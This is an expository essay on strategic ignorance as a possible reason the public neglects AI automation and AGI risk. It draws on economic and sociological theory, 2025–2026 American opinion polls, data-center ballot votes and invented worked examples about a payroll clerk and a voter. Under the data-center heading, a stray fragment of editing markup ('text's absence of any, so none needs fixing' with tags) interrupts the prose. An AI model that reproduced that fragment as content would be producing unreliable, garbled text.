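# Strategic ignorance of AI automation and AGI risks among the general public

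## What strategic ignorance means

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn or think about something because this spares a person distress, duty or blame. Economists and psychologists have used the idea to explain why some patients turn down free medical tests, and sociologists have used it to explain how company heads escape responsibility for what their staff did. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to people who ignore warnings about the technology. Many people say that AI worries them but do little about it. Strategic ignorance is one possible explanation, but there are several more ordinary ones, and it can be hard for an observer to tell them apart.

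### Five reasons for not having the answer

A payroll clerk might follow a link in her union's newsletter to a free test of how exposed her job is to AI, look at the first screen, and close the page.

She may not have understood what the test was, and perhaps took it for an advertisement. In that case she lacked information, and a clearer first screen would solve the problem. Or she may have understood it well enough, but it was the last day of the month and she had the wages to finish. If she judged that the answer was unlikely to be worth the effort, this is rational ignorance. She had no wish to stay ignorant and would happily have taken the answer if somebody had handed it to her. Or she may have had reasoned doubts about such tests. She may think that a questionnaire that asks for her job title and nothing about her employer cannot tell her much, even if the result were that her future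 was safe.

Now suppose she trusts the test and has ten minutes to spare, but closes the page because she is afraid of the answer. Or suppose she is not especially afraid, but closes it because a bad score would oblige her to act, for example by signing up for an evening course or putting off the new kitchen. Both are cases of information avoidance, which means declining free or cheap information that one knows is available.

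In a case of motivated disbelief, the clerk takes the test, gets a high score and decides that the test is rubbish. She may well be right. But if she would have believed a low score from the same test, she disbelieves the high one partly because it was unwelcome.

Only information avoidance and motivated disbelief count as strategic ignorance, because they are the only two of the five cases in which a person benefits from not knowing. The five cases also differ in what would change the person's behavior.

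| Name | What would change the clerk's conduct | Strategic ignorance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of information | An explanation of what the test is | No |
| Rational ignorance | A quicker test, or an answer that arrives unasked | No |
| Reasoned doubt | Evidence that the test predicts well | No |
| Information avoidance | A hint that the news is good, or a bearable way of acting on bad news | Yes |
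| Motivated disbelief | A result she likes better | Yes |

People can have several of these motives at once, and they can pass one off as another. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research in economics and psychology, points out that someone who dreads a medical result can tell herself and everyone else that the test was too expensive. The clerk could similarly blame a busy afternoon. The review also covers people who know roughly what they would find, such as someone who knows that her bank account is empty and still does not log in to look. The definition of strategic ignorance therefore has to include not dwelling on something as well as not learning it.

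Strategic ignorance need not be foolish. A person at risk of a genetic disorder may live happily without being tested until symptoms appear, and Golman and colleagues treat that happiness as a real benefit. Similarly, a clerk two years from retirement might be right not to find out how AI could affect their job.

### From bargaining to alibis

Ignorance can help a negotiator, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He started from the idea that a negotiator can gain by losing the freedom to give way. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. He can get it for $16,000 if he is acting for a board that has authorised no more and cannot meet again for months, provided the seller knows this. Similarly, a negotiator can gain by being unable to receive messages, because he cannot learn of the other side's final offer and so it cannot deter him from making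 his own. This also works only if the other side knows he is out of reach.

*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of his passages, includes an example from his later work in which a firm hands its debts to a collecting agency and no longer has to hear the debtors plead. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, confirmed the general conjecture in the laboratory, where people accepted almost any offer, even a bad one, from a proposer who could not see what it was worth to them. In all these cases another party knows about the ignorance, whereas the clerk closes her page alone and nobody concedes anything to her because of it.

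*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models both parties as selves of one person at different times. This person has time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that her later selves will not keep to the plans she makes today. She consumes something that affects her future welfare, and although she does not know how strongly, she can gradually find out for free. In the model, she may stop learning before she has the full answer. For example, someone might avoid cigarettes because she believes they are extremely dangerous. If she learned that the danger was serious but not extreme, she might start smoking next week. Carrillo and Mariotti call this choice to stop learning strategic ignorance, and in their model it leaves every one of her successive selves better off than complete learning would.

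Here ignorance restrains a person, but it can also weaken restraint. In *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58% of the participants in a restaurant-style experiment ignored free calorie information, and those at risk ate more as a result. The clerk is more like these diners than like the careful non-smoker, because not knowing her score lets her carry on as before.

In sociology, Linsey McGoey, who introduced the phrase to the field in 2007, defines strategic ignorance as the ability to exploit unknowns to gain or keep power. In an interview with New Humanist, she distinguished this from the psychologists' sense, a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. Her cases concern institutions. *The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) examined how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and argued that ignorance helps organisations deny liability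 after a crisis. The University of Essex's announcement of her book *The Unknowers*, titled *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), opens with Rupert Murdoch, who said when the British phone-hacking scandal broke in 2011 that he had known nothing of the crimes in his own company. The review *Oracles, ignorance and expertise* notes her term for such defences, "ignorance alibis".

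Ignorance is useful as an alibi only to someone who might otherwise be blamed. American lawyers informally call the principle that deliberately avoiding knowledge of one's own illegal acts is no defence the "ostrich instruction", and McGoey cites the conviction of executives at the energy company Enron as an example. A payroll clerk isn't accountable to anyone for the progress of AI. When writers apply the term "strategic ignorance" to the public rather than the powerful, most of what made it persuasive in McGoey's cases doesn't apply, so they have to show some other gain from not knowing, such as less dread or one fewer obligation.

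The transfer is defensible. The summary of McGoey's *Strategic unknowns* (2012) describes ignorance as a resource for people subject to power as well as for those who hold it. But McGoey also warns against treating strategic ignorance as only a psychological problem of individuals, because some groups have much more power than others to decide which facts come to light. If the clerk has never seen a figure for her occupation, someone in a better position to collect one may have preferred not to.

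### Automation and AGI are different things to ignore

AI automation is the use of AI to do work that people are now paid to do. Researchers often study it task by task, since AI can take over some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers which of their own tasks they would like AI agents (programs that carry out work in several steps without constant direction) to take over. They favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about job loss and lost enjoyment. People who ignore news about automation are therefore not always avoiding a threat.

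Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and surveys often give none, so respondents who say AGI worries them may have different things in mind. The most serious warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

A payroll clerk could have different reasons for ignoring automation risk and AGI risk. She can find information about how automation might affect her own job, or at least payroll clerks in general, and she can respond privately, for example by retraining. She might therefore avoid that information for fear of having to act on it. AGI risk comes with no such personal estimate, and retraining would not protect her from it, so if she avoids the subject strategically, dread is the likelier motive. She may also have no wish to stay ignorant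 but feel that there is nothing useful for her to learn. Worry about one's own job and worry about other people do differ in practice. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that people who work chiefly for status were highly concerned about their own jobs and less so about AI's effects on society.

People can reasonably doubt claims about both AI automation and AGI risk, because experts disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, and paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one. The conclusions were incompatible in 82.0% of the pairs on existential risk and 36.9% of those on employment. The researchers then looked for the root of each dispute, a disagreement that does not depend on any other.

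On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots concerned what causes what and 25.7% concerned forecasts. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8%, because the guests mostly argued about whether new jobs will replace old ones, as they have before. Values accounted for 11.1% of the roots on existential risk and 6.7% on jobs. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it is impossible to control advanced AI permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast the technology will arrive and whether its failures would be recoverable.

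Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons podcast guests gave for their opinions. These may not be the reasons that led the guests to those opinions, and podcast guests are not the general public. Still, a layperson who has heard both men and remains unconvinced shares that doubt with respected thinkers. Philosophers also treat such doubts as arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the sceptics' case on its merits, and a reader could finish it either agreeing or disagreeing with them.

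### "AGI ostriches"

People who take AI risk seriously have long suspected that some of their opponents would rather not know about it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) says that he first wrote of "AI risk deniers" in 2015, and he bases his definition of denial on the one used for climate change. His catalogue of objections, which builds partly on a list by Alan Turing, includes "Heads in the Sand". He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggested that people might reject information about superintelligent machines because the idea of being outdone by computers hurts their self-worth. Yampolskiy grants that the evidence about future systems is weaker, and that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about them.

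In the February blog post *Ostriches and AGI risks*, the futurist David Wood (2023) described arguing on social media with people he called "AGI ostriches". One told him that the probability of AGI was zero, and another that an off switch would settle the matter. When he offered a link to an analysis, he was told that nothing he had written could possibly be relevant. His explanation describes motivated disbelief. He thinks these people cannot picture a solution that would work without doing harm of its own, find that thought "too horrible to contemplate", and conclude that the risk must be unreal.

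It is also a guess about what strangers were thinking. One of the ostriches said he would not reply because arguments on social media never change anyone's mind, which sounds more like rational ignorance. Wood put the main burden on campaigners, who he thought had to change first by disowning overconfident claims about AGI and explaining both the dangers and the possible remedies in plain language. A commenter suggested that people who trust in laws and controls, possibly including Wood, may do so because they cannot bear to think that these will fail.

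The reader's reply shows the danger of this kind of explanation, which can be applied to any opponent. An extreme example is an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, by the pseudonymous A. Nobody. He argues that AGI will inevitably destroy humanity and lists some replies he expects, including that there are too many unknowns to call anything inevitable. He then declares that all of these are psychological defence mechanisms and none is a logical objection. But "too many unknowns" is a fairly good logical objection. If every disagreement is treated as a symptom, no reply could show that he is wrong.

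### What would prove it

Calling someone strategically ignorant requires evidence that they either turned down relevant information that was easy to get or judged it by how unwelcome it was.

Golman and colleagues count avoidance as "active" only if the person knows that the information exists, and either can have it free or would refuse it even if it were free. They exclude people who are merely saving their attention, since even free information takes time to read. Their definition also needs a relevance condition, because skipping a test that bears on none of one's beliefs or choices avoids nothing. Even then, someone might refuse a test because they honestly distrust it. Comparing people who expect different results helps check for this. If clerks who expect good news take the test and equally sceptical clerks who expect bad news decline it, distrust of the test does not explain the difference.

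Testing whether people judge evidence by how unwelcome it is requires showing the same evidence to people with different stakes. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which negotiators read the papers of a legal case, predicted the judge's ruling, and were paid for accuracy. Those who knew which side they would represent before reading made far more biased predictions than those who found out afterward.

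Inaction alone proves neither strategic ignorance nor denial. Yampolskiy's definition of denial includes people who accept the risk and fail to act on it, but a clerk who takes the test, believes the result and stays in her job may lack the savings to retrain. The standard is strict and will miss real cases, such as a clerk who has stopped opening the union newsletter and so never has a test to refuse. McGoey told New Humanist that the most successful strategic ignorance is the kind nobody can detect.

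## What people say about AI, and how little priority they give it

Pollsters can ask people whether they know about AI (awareness), whether it worries them (concern), whether they count it among the most important problems facing the country (salience), and whether they have done anything about it (action). Strategic ignorance isn't needed to explain why someone who has never heard of AI ignores it. If people know about AI and worry about it but still rank it below the price of groceries, strategic ignorance is one possible explanation, though they may simply find grocery prices more pressing. Most of the polling is American and may not reflect opinion elsewhere.

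### Most Americans have met AI

The share of American adults who said they never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Daily use rose from 14% to 21% over the same months. At work, the share who never used AI fell from 58% to 45%. These figures come from the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) by NORC, a research organisation based at the University of Chicago, which drew on a poll of 1,090 adults.

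This kind of familiarity can be shallow. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening may never have come across the term AGI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, described public knowledge of the technology as "broad, but not deep". The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

Still, nearly everyone now has something to say about AI. In a March phone poll of 1,397 adults by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said less fast, while about 3% gave no answer. People do answer polls on subjects they have barely thought about, so some respondents may have formed their expectations during the call.

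### Worry outweighs enthusiasm

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Among adults under 30, concern is still rising, and 55% are now more concerned than excited.

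A result like this could come from the choice of question, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares Pew's question with those in four other surveys. It includes only surveys that recruited people at random, which excludes online panels that anyone can join. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the margin varied a lot. On Pew's question, which offers a middle answer that many people choose, the concerned outnumber the excited by more than five to one. When Quinnipiac's interviewers asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. In the most recent of the five, an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

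The Pew Research Center found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults on May 13–15, whose question did not specify a period, 65% said AI would decrease the number of jobs available, 18% said it would increase the number and 17% said it would have no effect. Workers are less worried about their own jobs, perhaps because people often expect a general harm to fall on somebody else. Gallup found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

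Pollsters have also begun to ask about the dangers that people associate with AGI. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. This may read too much into the answers, because the question itself brings up the threat and "could potentially" sets a low bar. A person who had never thought about extinction might well answer "somewhat", though this is a less likely explanation for the 38% who were very concerned. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

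Very few people in that survey wanted to stop AI completely. They wanted to slow it down, although most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October had similar results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

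Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) had reported a higher figure, 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The difference does not mean that alarm eased over the summer, because YouGov, which also conducts the CBS surveys, samples from a panel that people sign up for, while NORC recruits its panel at random. Trends can be read safely only within one pollster's series, and both Pew's and Gallup's rose.

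### How far the parties differ

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. When Pew asked about concern and excitement, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, a gap of 24 points between the parties. The gap was about as wide in the Associated Press-NORC poll, where around three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast.

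The difference may arise partly because the YouGov figure counts only people with the strongest opinion, so it leaves out Republicans who found the risks fairly serious. CBS News, which used the same polling firm in the same week, reported that views of AI did not closely follow age or partisanship. When Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters in April, 64% of independents had an unfavorable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats.

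Neither party has gained much from this worry in the polls. Fox's respondents favored the Democrats by 51% to 46% on which party would handle AI better, a gap within the margin of error. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and about four in ten in the October poll trusted neither party on it. A voter who wants to act on a worry about AI has therefore had to guess which candidate would help.

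### Hardly anyone names it first

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, so people have to think of the answer themselves (Gallup, 2026). The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than one person in 200 gave an answer in that category in the July 1–19 survey, and the highest figure in the seven most recent surveys was 1%, in April (Gallup, 2026). Later results in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* show no month above 1% through September. People could name more than one problem, and the July answers add up to 133%, so few people mentioned AI even as an additional problem.

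The category probably misses some people who have AI in mind. If the clerk thinks that software will replace her, she may answer "unemployment", which Gallup would count as an economic problem. The share of adults who call unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). But it rose by 18 points among Democrats and only four among Republicans. Since the two parties differ much less in Pew's question about AI, the rise seems to reflect opinions of the Republican government more than worry about AI.

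An issue that ranks low on Gallup's list may not stay there. Economic problems together made up 17% of mentions in January 2007 and 86% in February 2009, after the financial crash. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls AI a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election but predicts that it will be the most important issue in 2028, because he expects it to start disrupting voters' own lives before then. If he is right, people are neglecting AI now because it has not yet affected them much.

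Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, but not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue for them. But when voters had to pick the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to the CBS News (2026) exit poll results.

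These findings are compatible, because a voter can call half a dozen issues a major factor but can choose only one as the most important. AI does well when people rate issues one at a time but badly when they rank them. Some rankings also leave AI out. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported that in the CNN exit poll, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those six answers add up to 100%, so voters apparently could not choose AI. Gallup's open question does not have this limitation.

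In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation and the cost of living appeared in 93% of their answers, and AI or data centers in 6%. Shortly before the vote, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that voters ranked the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran highest.

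Money and politics also come first in other countries. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) explains that between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem. The economy was the most common answer worldwide. In Ireland, 57% of adults named economic problems or affordability, the Associated Press' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports. The United States was one of nine countries where politics came first. Answers like these leave little room for AI anywhere, and a problem named by 1% of a country's sample would have been named by only about ten people. Because the interviews ended in October 2025, they cannot show whether AI has since become a higher priority faster in other countries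 than in the United States.

### Votes against data centers

text's absence of any, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
American voters have acted on a large scale in one way, by limiting the construction of data centers. In November 2026 they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to do this, according to a group of survey researchers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Ohio banned construction outright, and Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium. The count slightly overstates the number of data center measures because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

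Polls showed the opposition well before the vote. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In the researchers' own survey of 1,000 adults in August, 65% were opposed, including 52% of Republicans.

But the reasons people gave for opposing data centers were mostly not about automation or AGI. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Many of these people might have objected just as much to another industrial site, such as a cement works. General dislike of AI may still have played a part, even among people who gave other reasons, because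 the CBS News exit poll found that voters who saw AI doing more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centers in their community.

The researchers also suggest that the backlash helped the Democrats win. In August, 48% of data center opponents said they intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The association held after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics, but a correlation with stated voting intentions does not establish that data centers changed anyone's vote.

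People acted on data centers first because a data center has an address and a planning application, and a vote can stop it. There was no public vote on whether an employer may replace its payroll department with software, or whether a company may build AGI.

Pollsters have asked much less about other kinds of action, such as writing to a representative, joining a campaign, retraining or following AI news closely. The claim that a worried public does little rests largely on a lack of visible activity. The figures above would not count the clerk if she had enrolled in an evening course. NORC found that daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. Some of those workers may be learning the tools to protect their jobs, while others may only want to save time.

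Others do nothing because they see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Job loss, including his own, was his main worry about AI. But he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He lacks efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that he could take part in it. Strategic ignorance describes him badly, because he has neither avoided the subject nor talked himself out of the danger. Many people share his doubts about whether anyone will act on their behalf. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), based on the May survey, reports that two-thirds of respondents thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that AI is used appropriately. These respondents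 were also especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country.

### Does one worry push out another?

AI might also rank low because people are already worried about other things. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, a person can only worry so much at one time, so a new worry displaces an old one. Psychologists have used this to explain why concern about climate change might fade when a more immediate problem arises. If the same is true of AI, rising prices and a war would leave Americans with little worry left for it.

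The coronavirus pandemic suddenly gave people a new worry. The Pew Research Center has asked over the years whether various matters are "a very big problem" for the country, and the percentages who said yes changed as follows.

| Problem | Sept 2019 | June 2020 | April 2021 | Feb 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affordability of healthcare | 66 | 57 | 56 | 67 | 73 |
| Federal budget deficit | 53 | 47 | 49 | 57 | 64 |
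| Illegal immigration | 43 | 28 | 48 | 48 | 38 |
| Unemployment | – | 50 | 41 | 25 | 36 |

In June 2020, a few months into the pandemic, half the country called unemployment a very big problem, and the other three worries had all dropped since the previous autumn. This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts, and Gallup's data fit it too. The average share of Americans who worried "a great deal" across the issues Gallup tracks was 38% at the onset of the pandemic, lower than in any year since, according to Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026).

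The later figures fit the idea of a fixed pool of worry less well. Concern about immigration had more than recovered by April 2021, but concern about healthcare costs was still only 57% in May 2024, when the virus can hardly have been displacing it. Between February 2025 and April 2026, several worries grew together. The share of Democrats who called unemployment a very big problem rose from 27% to 45%, the deficit from 47% to 66%, and inflation from 53% to 74%. Over roughly the same period, the share of Republicans who said this of inflation fell from 73% to 55%. If the amount people could worry were fixed, it would not grow in one party while shrinking in the other. People seem able to worry about as many problems as they think the country has, and how many they think it has depends partly on who is governing.

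Climate change is hard to use as a test of the hypothesis because it already has such low priority. In Gallup's July survey, 1% of people named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem, hardly more than named technology, so a war or a recession could not push either much lower. The hypothesis also implies that AI should gain priority when other worries recede, and there is little sign of this so far. Mentions of economic problems in Gallup's series fell from 38% in August 2026 to 31% in September while technology stayed at 1% or below, although one month is a short test.

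A weaker version of the idea, that attention is limited even if worry is not, is more plausible. A person can easily tell Pew that one more problem is very big. But someone answering Gallup's question names only one or two problems, and has similarly few evenings to read about a problem or go to a meeting. They could worry about AI for years and never get round to doing either. That is closer to rational ignorance than to strategic ignorance, because they would have no wish to avoid the subject.

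### The puzzle that remains

Most American adults use AI at least occasionally, about seven in ten expect it to reduce the number of jobs, and more than a third say they are very concerned that it could threaten human survival. The public is therefore no longer generally unaware of AI. The puzzle is why hardly anyone names it as the country's most important problem, and why the clearest action so far has been against data centers, mostly for local reasons, rather than over jobs or AGI.

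Strategic ignorance would produce this pattern, since it includes not dwelling on what one already knows. So would having bills to worry about, not trusting either party, or seeing no obvious way to act. Opinion polls cannot separate these explanations, because pollsters ask people what they think and do not usually offer them information they could decline.

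## Choosing not to find out, and not having reason to

Experimenters can offer people information and count how many refuse it, but the count doesn't distinguish those who dread the answer from those who can't be bothered to read it. It helps to work out first what the information would be worth to a person, and then which part of that value an experiment has changed.

### What it is worth to find out

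The value of finding something out can be written as a sum:

*Value = (chance that it changes what one does × gain from acting differently) − cost of attention ± anticipatory utility*

The part in brackets is the information's practical use. It is zero if the answer could not change anything the person does, however important the subject. The cost of attention is the time and effort needed to find and understand the answer. Anticipatory utility is the pleasure or distress people feel now about what they expect to happen later. It is positive if they expect the answer to be mostly a relief and negative if they expect it to be mostly a worry.

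People who follow this rule find out when the total is above zero. In rational ignorance, the effort of paying attention pushes the total below zero, so the ignorance ends when somebody gives them the answer. In strategic ignorance, the last term, dread of the answer, pushes the total below zero. The ignorance then persists even when finding out takes no effort, because the dread is no weaker.

Standard economics leaves out the last term, but Golman and colleagues describe several models that include it. In one of these, Kőszegi's 2003 model, patients are less likely to seek a diagnosis when the possible illness is more serious, even though they then have more to gain from treatment. They never avoid a diagnosis if they know the illness is perfectly treatable.

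The last term, "anticipatory utility", also has to cover duty and blame, although the name is awkward for them. Doing nothing about a danger feels worse once someone knows of it.

Effort and dread can also combine. Suppose some information has a practical use worth $100 to a person, but reading it would take effort she values at $60 and cause worry she values at another $60. Neither alone would stop her, but together they outweigh the $100. She would read the information if doing so took no effort, so by Golman and colleagues' definition she is not avoiding it, even though she would also have read it if it didn't worry her.

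Outside the laboratory, people's reactions when information comes to them are one clue to whether they are choosing not to find out. *Psychoanalytic contributions in distinguishing willful ignorance and rational knowledge avoidance* cites a definition in which willfully ignorant people avoid every situation where they might learn something, even by accident. Someone who is only saving effort has no reason to leave the room when the radio news turns to AI.

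### A worker checks her job

The payroll clerk can take a free test of how exposed her job is to AI. All the numbers here are invented. She thinks there is a 30% chance that her job is highly exposed, and she trusts the test to settle the question. If the test shows high exposure, there is a one-in-three chance that she will retrain in time, so the chance that the test changes what she does is 10%. Retraining in time would leave her $6,000 better off after paying for the course, so the test's practical value to her is 10% of $6,000, or $600. The test would take part of an evening, which she values at $60. Leaving her feelings aside, she would gain $540 on average by taking it.

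Bad news would raise her estimate of the risk from 30% to 100%, or 70 percentage points. Good news would lower it by only 30 points but is more likely, so on average the two cancel out, since 30% of 70 and 70% of 30 are both 21. The last term would be zero if a point of bad news upset her as much as a point of good news pleased her, and it is negative only if bad news affects her more. Suppose a point of bad news causes her $50 worth of distress and a point of good news $20 worth of relief. The last term is then 21 × ($20 − $50), or −$630, and she closes the page.

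The table shows how her decision changes with her circumstances.

| Situation | Practical use | Attention | Feelings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | $600 | −$60 | −$630 | −$90 |
| The result takes no effort to get | $600 | $0 | −$630 | −$30 |
| She feels no dread or relief | $600 | −$60 | $0 | $540 |
| The union pays $2,000 toward the course | $800 | −$60 | −$630 | $110 |
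| There is nothing she could do about bad news | $0 | −$60 | −$630 | −$690 |

Help with the course changes her mind, but making the test effortless does not. Her financial self-interest favors learning in every row except the last. A real clerk may well be in that last row, for example if she has no savings to live on while she retrains, and closing the page would then be sensible.

Medical studies suggest that people are more willing to find something out when they can act on the answer. Golman and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) that asked people whether they would take a genetic test. Depending on the version of the question, 33% to 47% were willing when no treatment existed, compared with 80% to 93% when one did. A treatment also makes the test more useful, so this difference does not show that dread kept the others away. Ferrer and colleagues (2015) came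 closer to isolating dread. They found that people who expected bad news to devastate them were less keen to find out, except when they believed they could reduce the risk.

The asymmetry between good and bad news also cannot fully explain avoidance. Golman and colleagues point out that it would make people avoid information far more often than they do. In one experiment, participants paid to learn a fact that could not affect their best choice. The last term should therefore also include curiosity, as a positive value.

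### A voter studies AGI policy

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clerk is also a voter and considers spending ten hours on AGI policy before an election, which would take attention she values at $200. There is a 20% chance that what she learns will change her vote, and a one in 10 million chance that her vote will decide the election. The better policy would make her $1,000 better off. The expected practical value of those hours to her is then 20% × 1/10,000,000 × $1,000, or two thousandths of a cent.

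The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that it is rational for people to stay ignorant, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election and a citizen therefore gains almost nothing personally from being well informed.

The same reasoning applies to AGI, even though the warnings are about the voter's own survival. Suppose that electing the right candidate were certain to save the clerk's life, and that she valued her life at $10 million. Ten hours of study would still be worth only 20 cents to her. Everybody can want to prevent a danger without anyone having a selfish reason to read about it, since one person's knowledge makes almost no difference to the danger. People sometimes overlook this when they doubt warnings about AI because they think that if the danger were real, everybody would want to prevent it and somebody would.

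In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan extended the argument from not learning about an issue to believing whatever one likes about it. A shopper who is wrong about a product wastes her own money, but a voter who is wrong about a policy is barely harmed by her own mistake, so she can believe whatever feels best. Caplan called this "rational irrationality". Applied to AGI, this means that people don't need a strong motive to dismiss the risk. It may be enough that the idea sounds odd, that a party they oppose is worried about it, or that they own some shares in a chip maker.

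All of this assumes that the voter considers only the effects on herself. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan dropped that assumption in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). In a larger country, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the winner's policies affect more people. These effects roughly cancel out, so for someone who cares about others, the expected benefit of a vote does not approach zero as the electorate grows.

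If the better policy is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, the total gain is $300 billion, and the clerk's ten hours are worth $6,000 to the country. If she values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of her own, the hours are worth $600 to her, three times what they cost. At a hundredth, they are worth $60, and she should do something else. She breaks even if she values a stranger's dollar at a little over three cents. Many people give to charities that do less good per dollar than her ten hours would, so Downs's argument does not excuse everyone.

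The 20% is probably too high. Ten hours of reading helps the country only if the candidates differ on AGI and she ends up choosing the better one. Many voters agree with neither party on AI policy, and the experts she would read disagree with each other. If the reading is as likely to mislead her as to inform her, its practical use falls back to about zero, no matter how much she cares about other people. She might do better to spend the ten hours on a campaign or a letter to her representative, but she would still have to choose the right side.

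The clerk loses $540 by not knowing about her own job, so only strong feelings would make her choose not to know. A self-interested voter loses nothing if she ignores AGI policy, so a slight distaste for the subject, or just the effort of reading about it, would be enough to put her off. The fact that someone has never read about AGI policy is therefore almost no evidence of whether the subject frightens her.

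### People who pay not to know

Some people give up money to stay ignorant, which is the clearest evidence that feelings can keep people from finding something out. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two incurable herpes viruses. 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first virus, and 16% did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most of them considered more serious. Laziness would not explain why people paid, or why more of them paid to avoid the worse news. Still, most participants did not pay to avoid either result.

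Eil and Rao (2011) varied what people expected to hear by giving each participant a hint about their score on an intelligence test or about how other participants had rated their looks. People whose hint was worse than they had expected were less likely to want the full result, and some paid not to see it.

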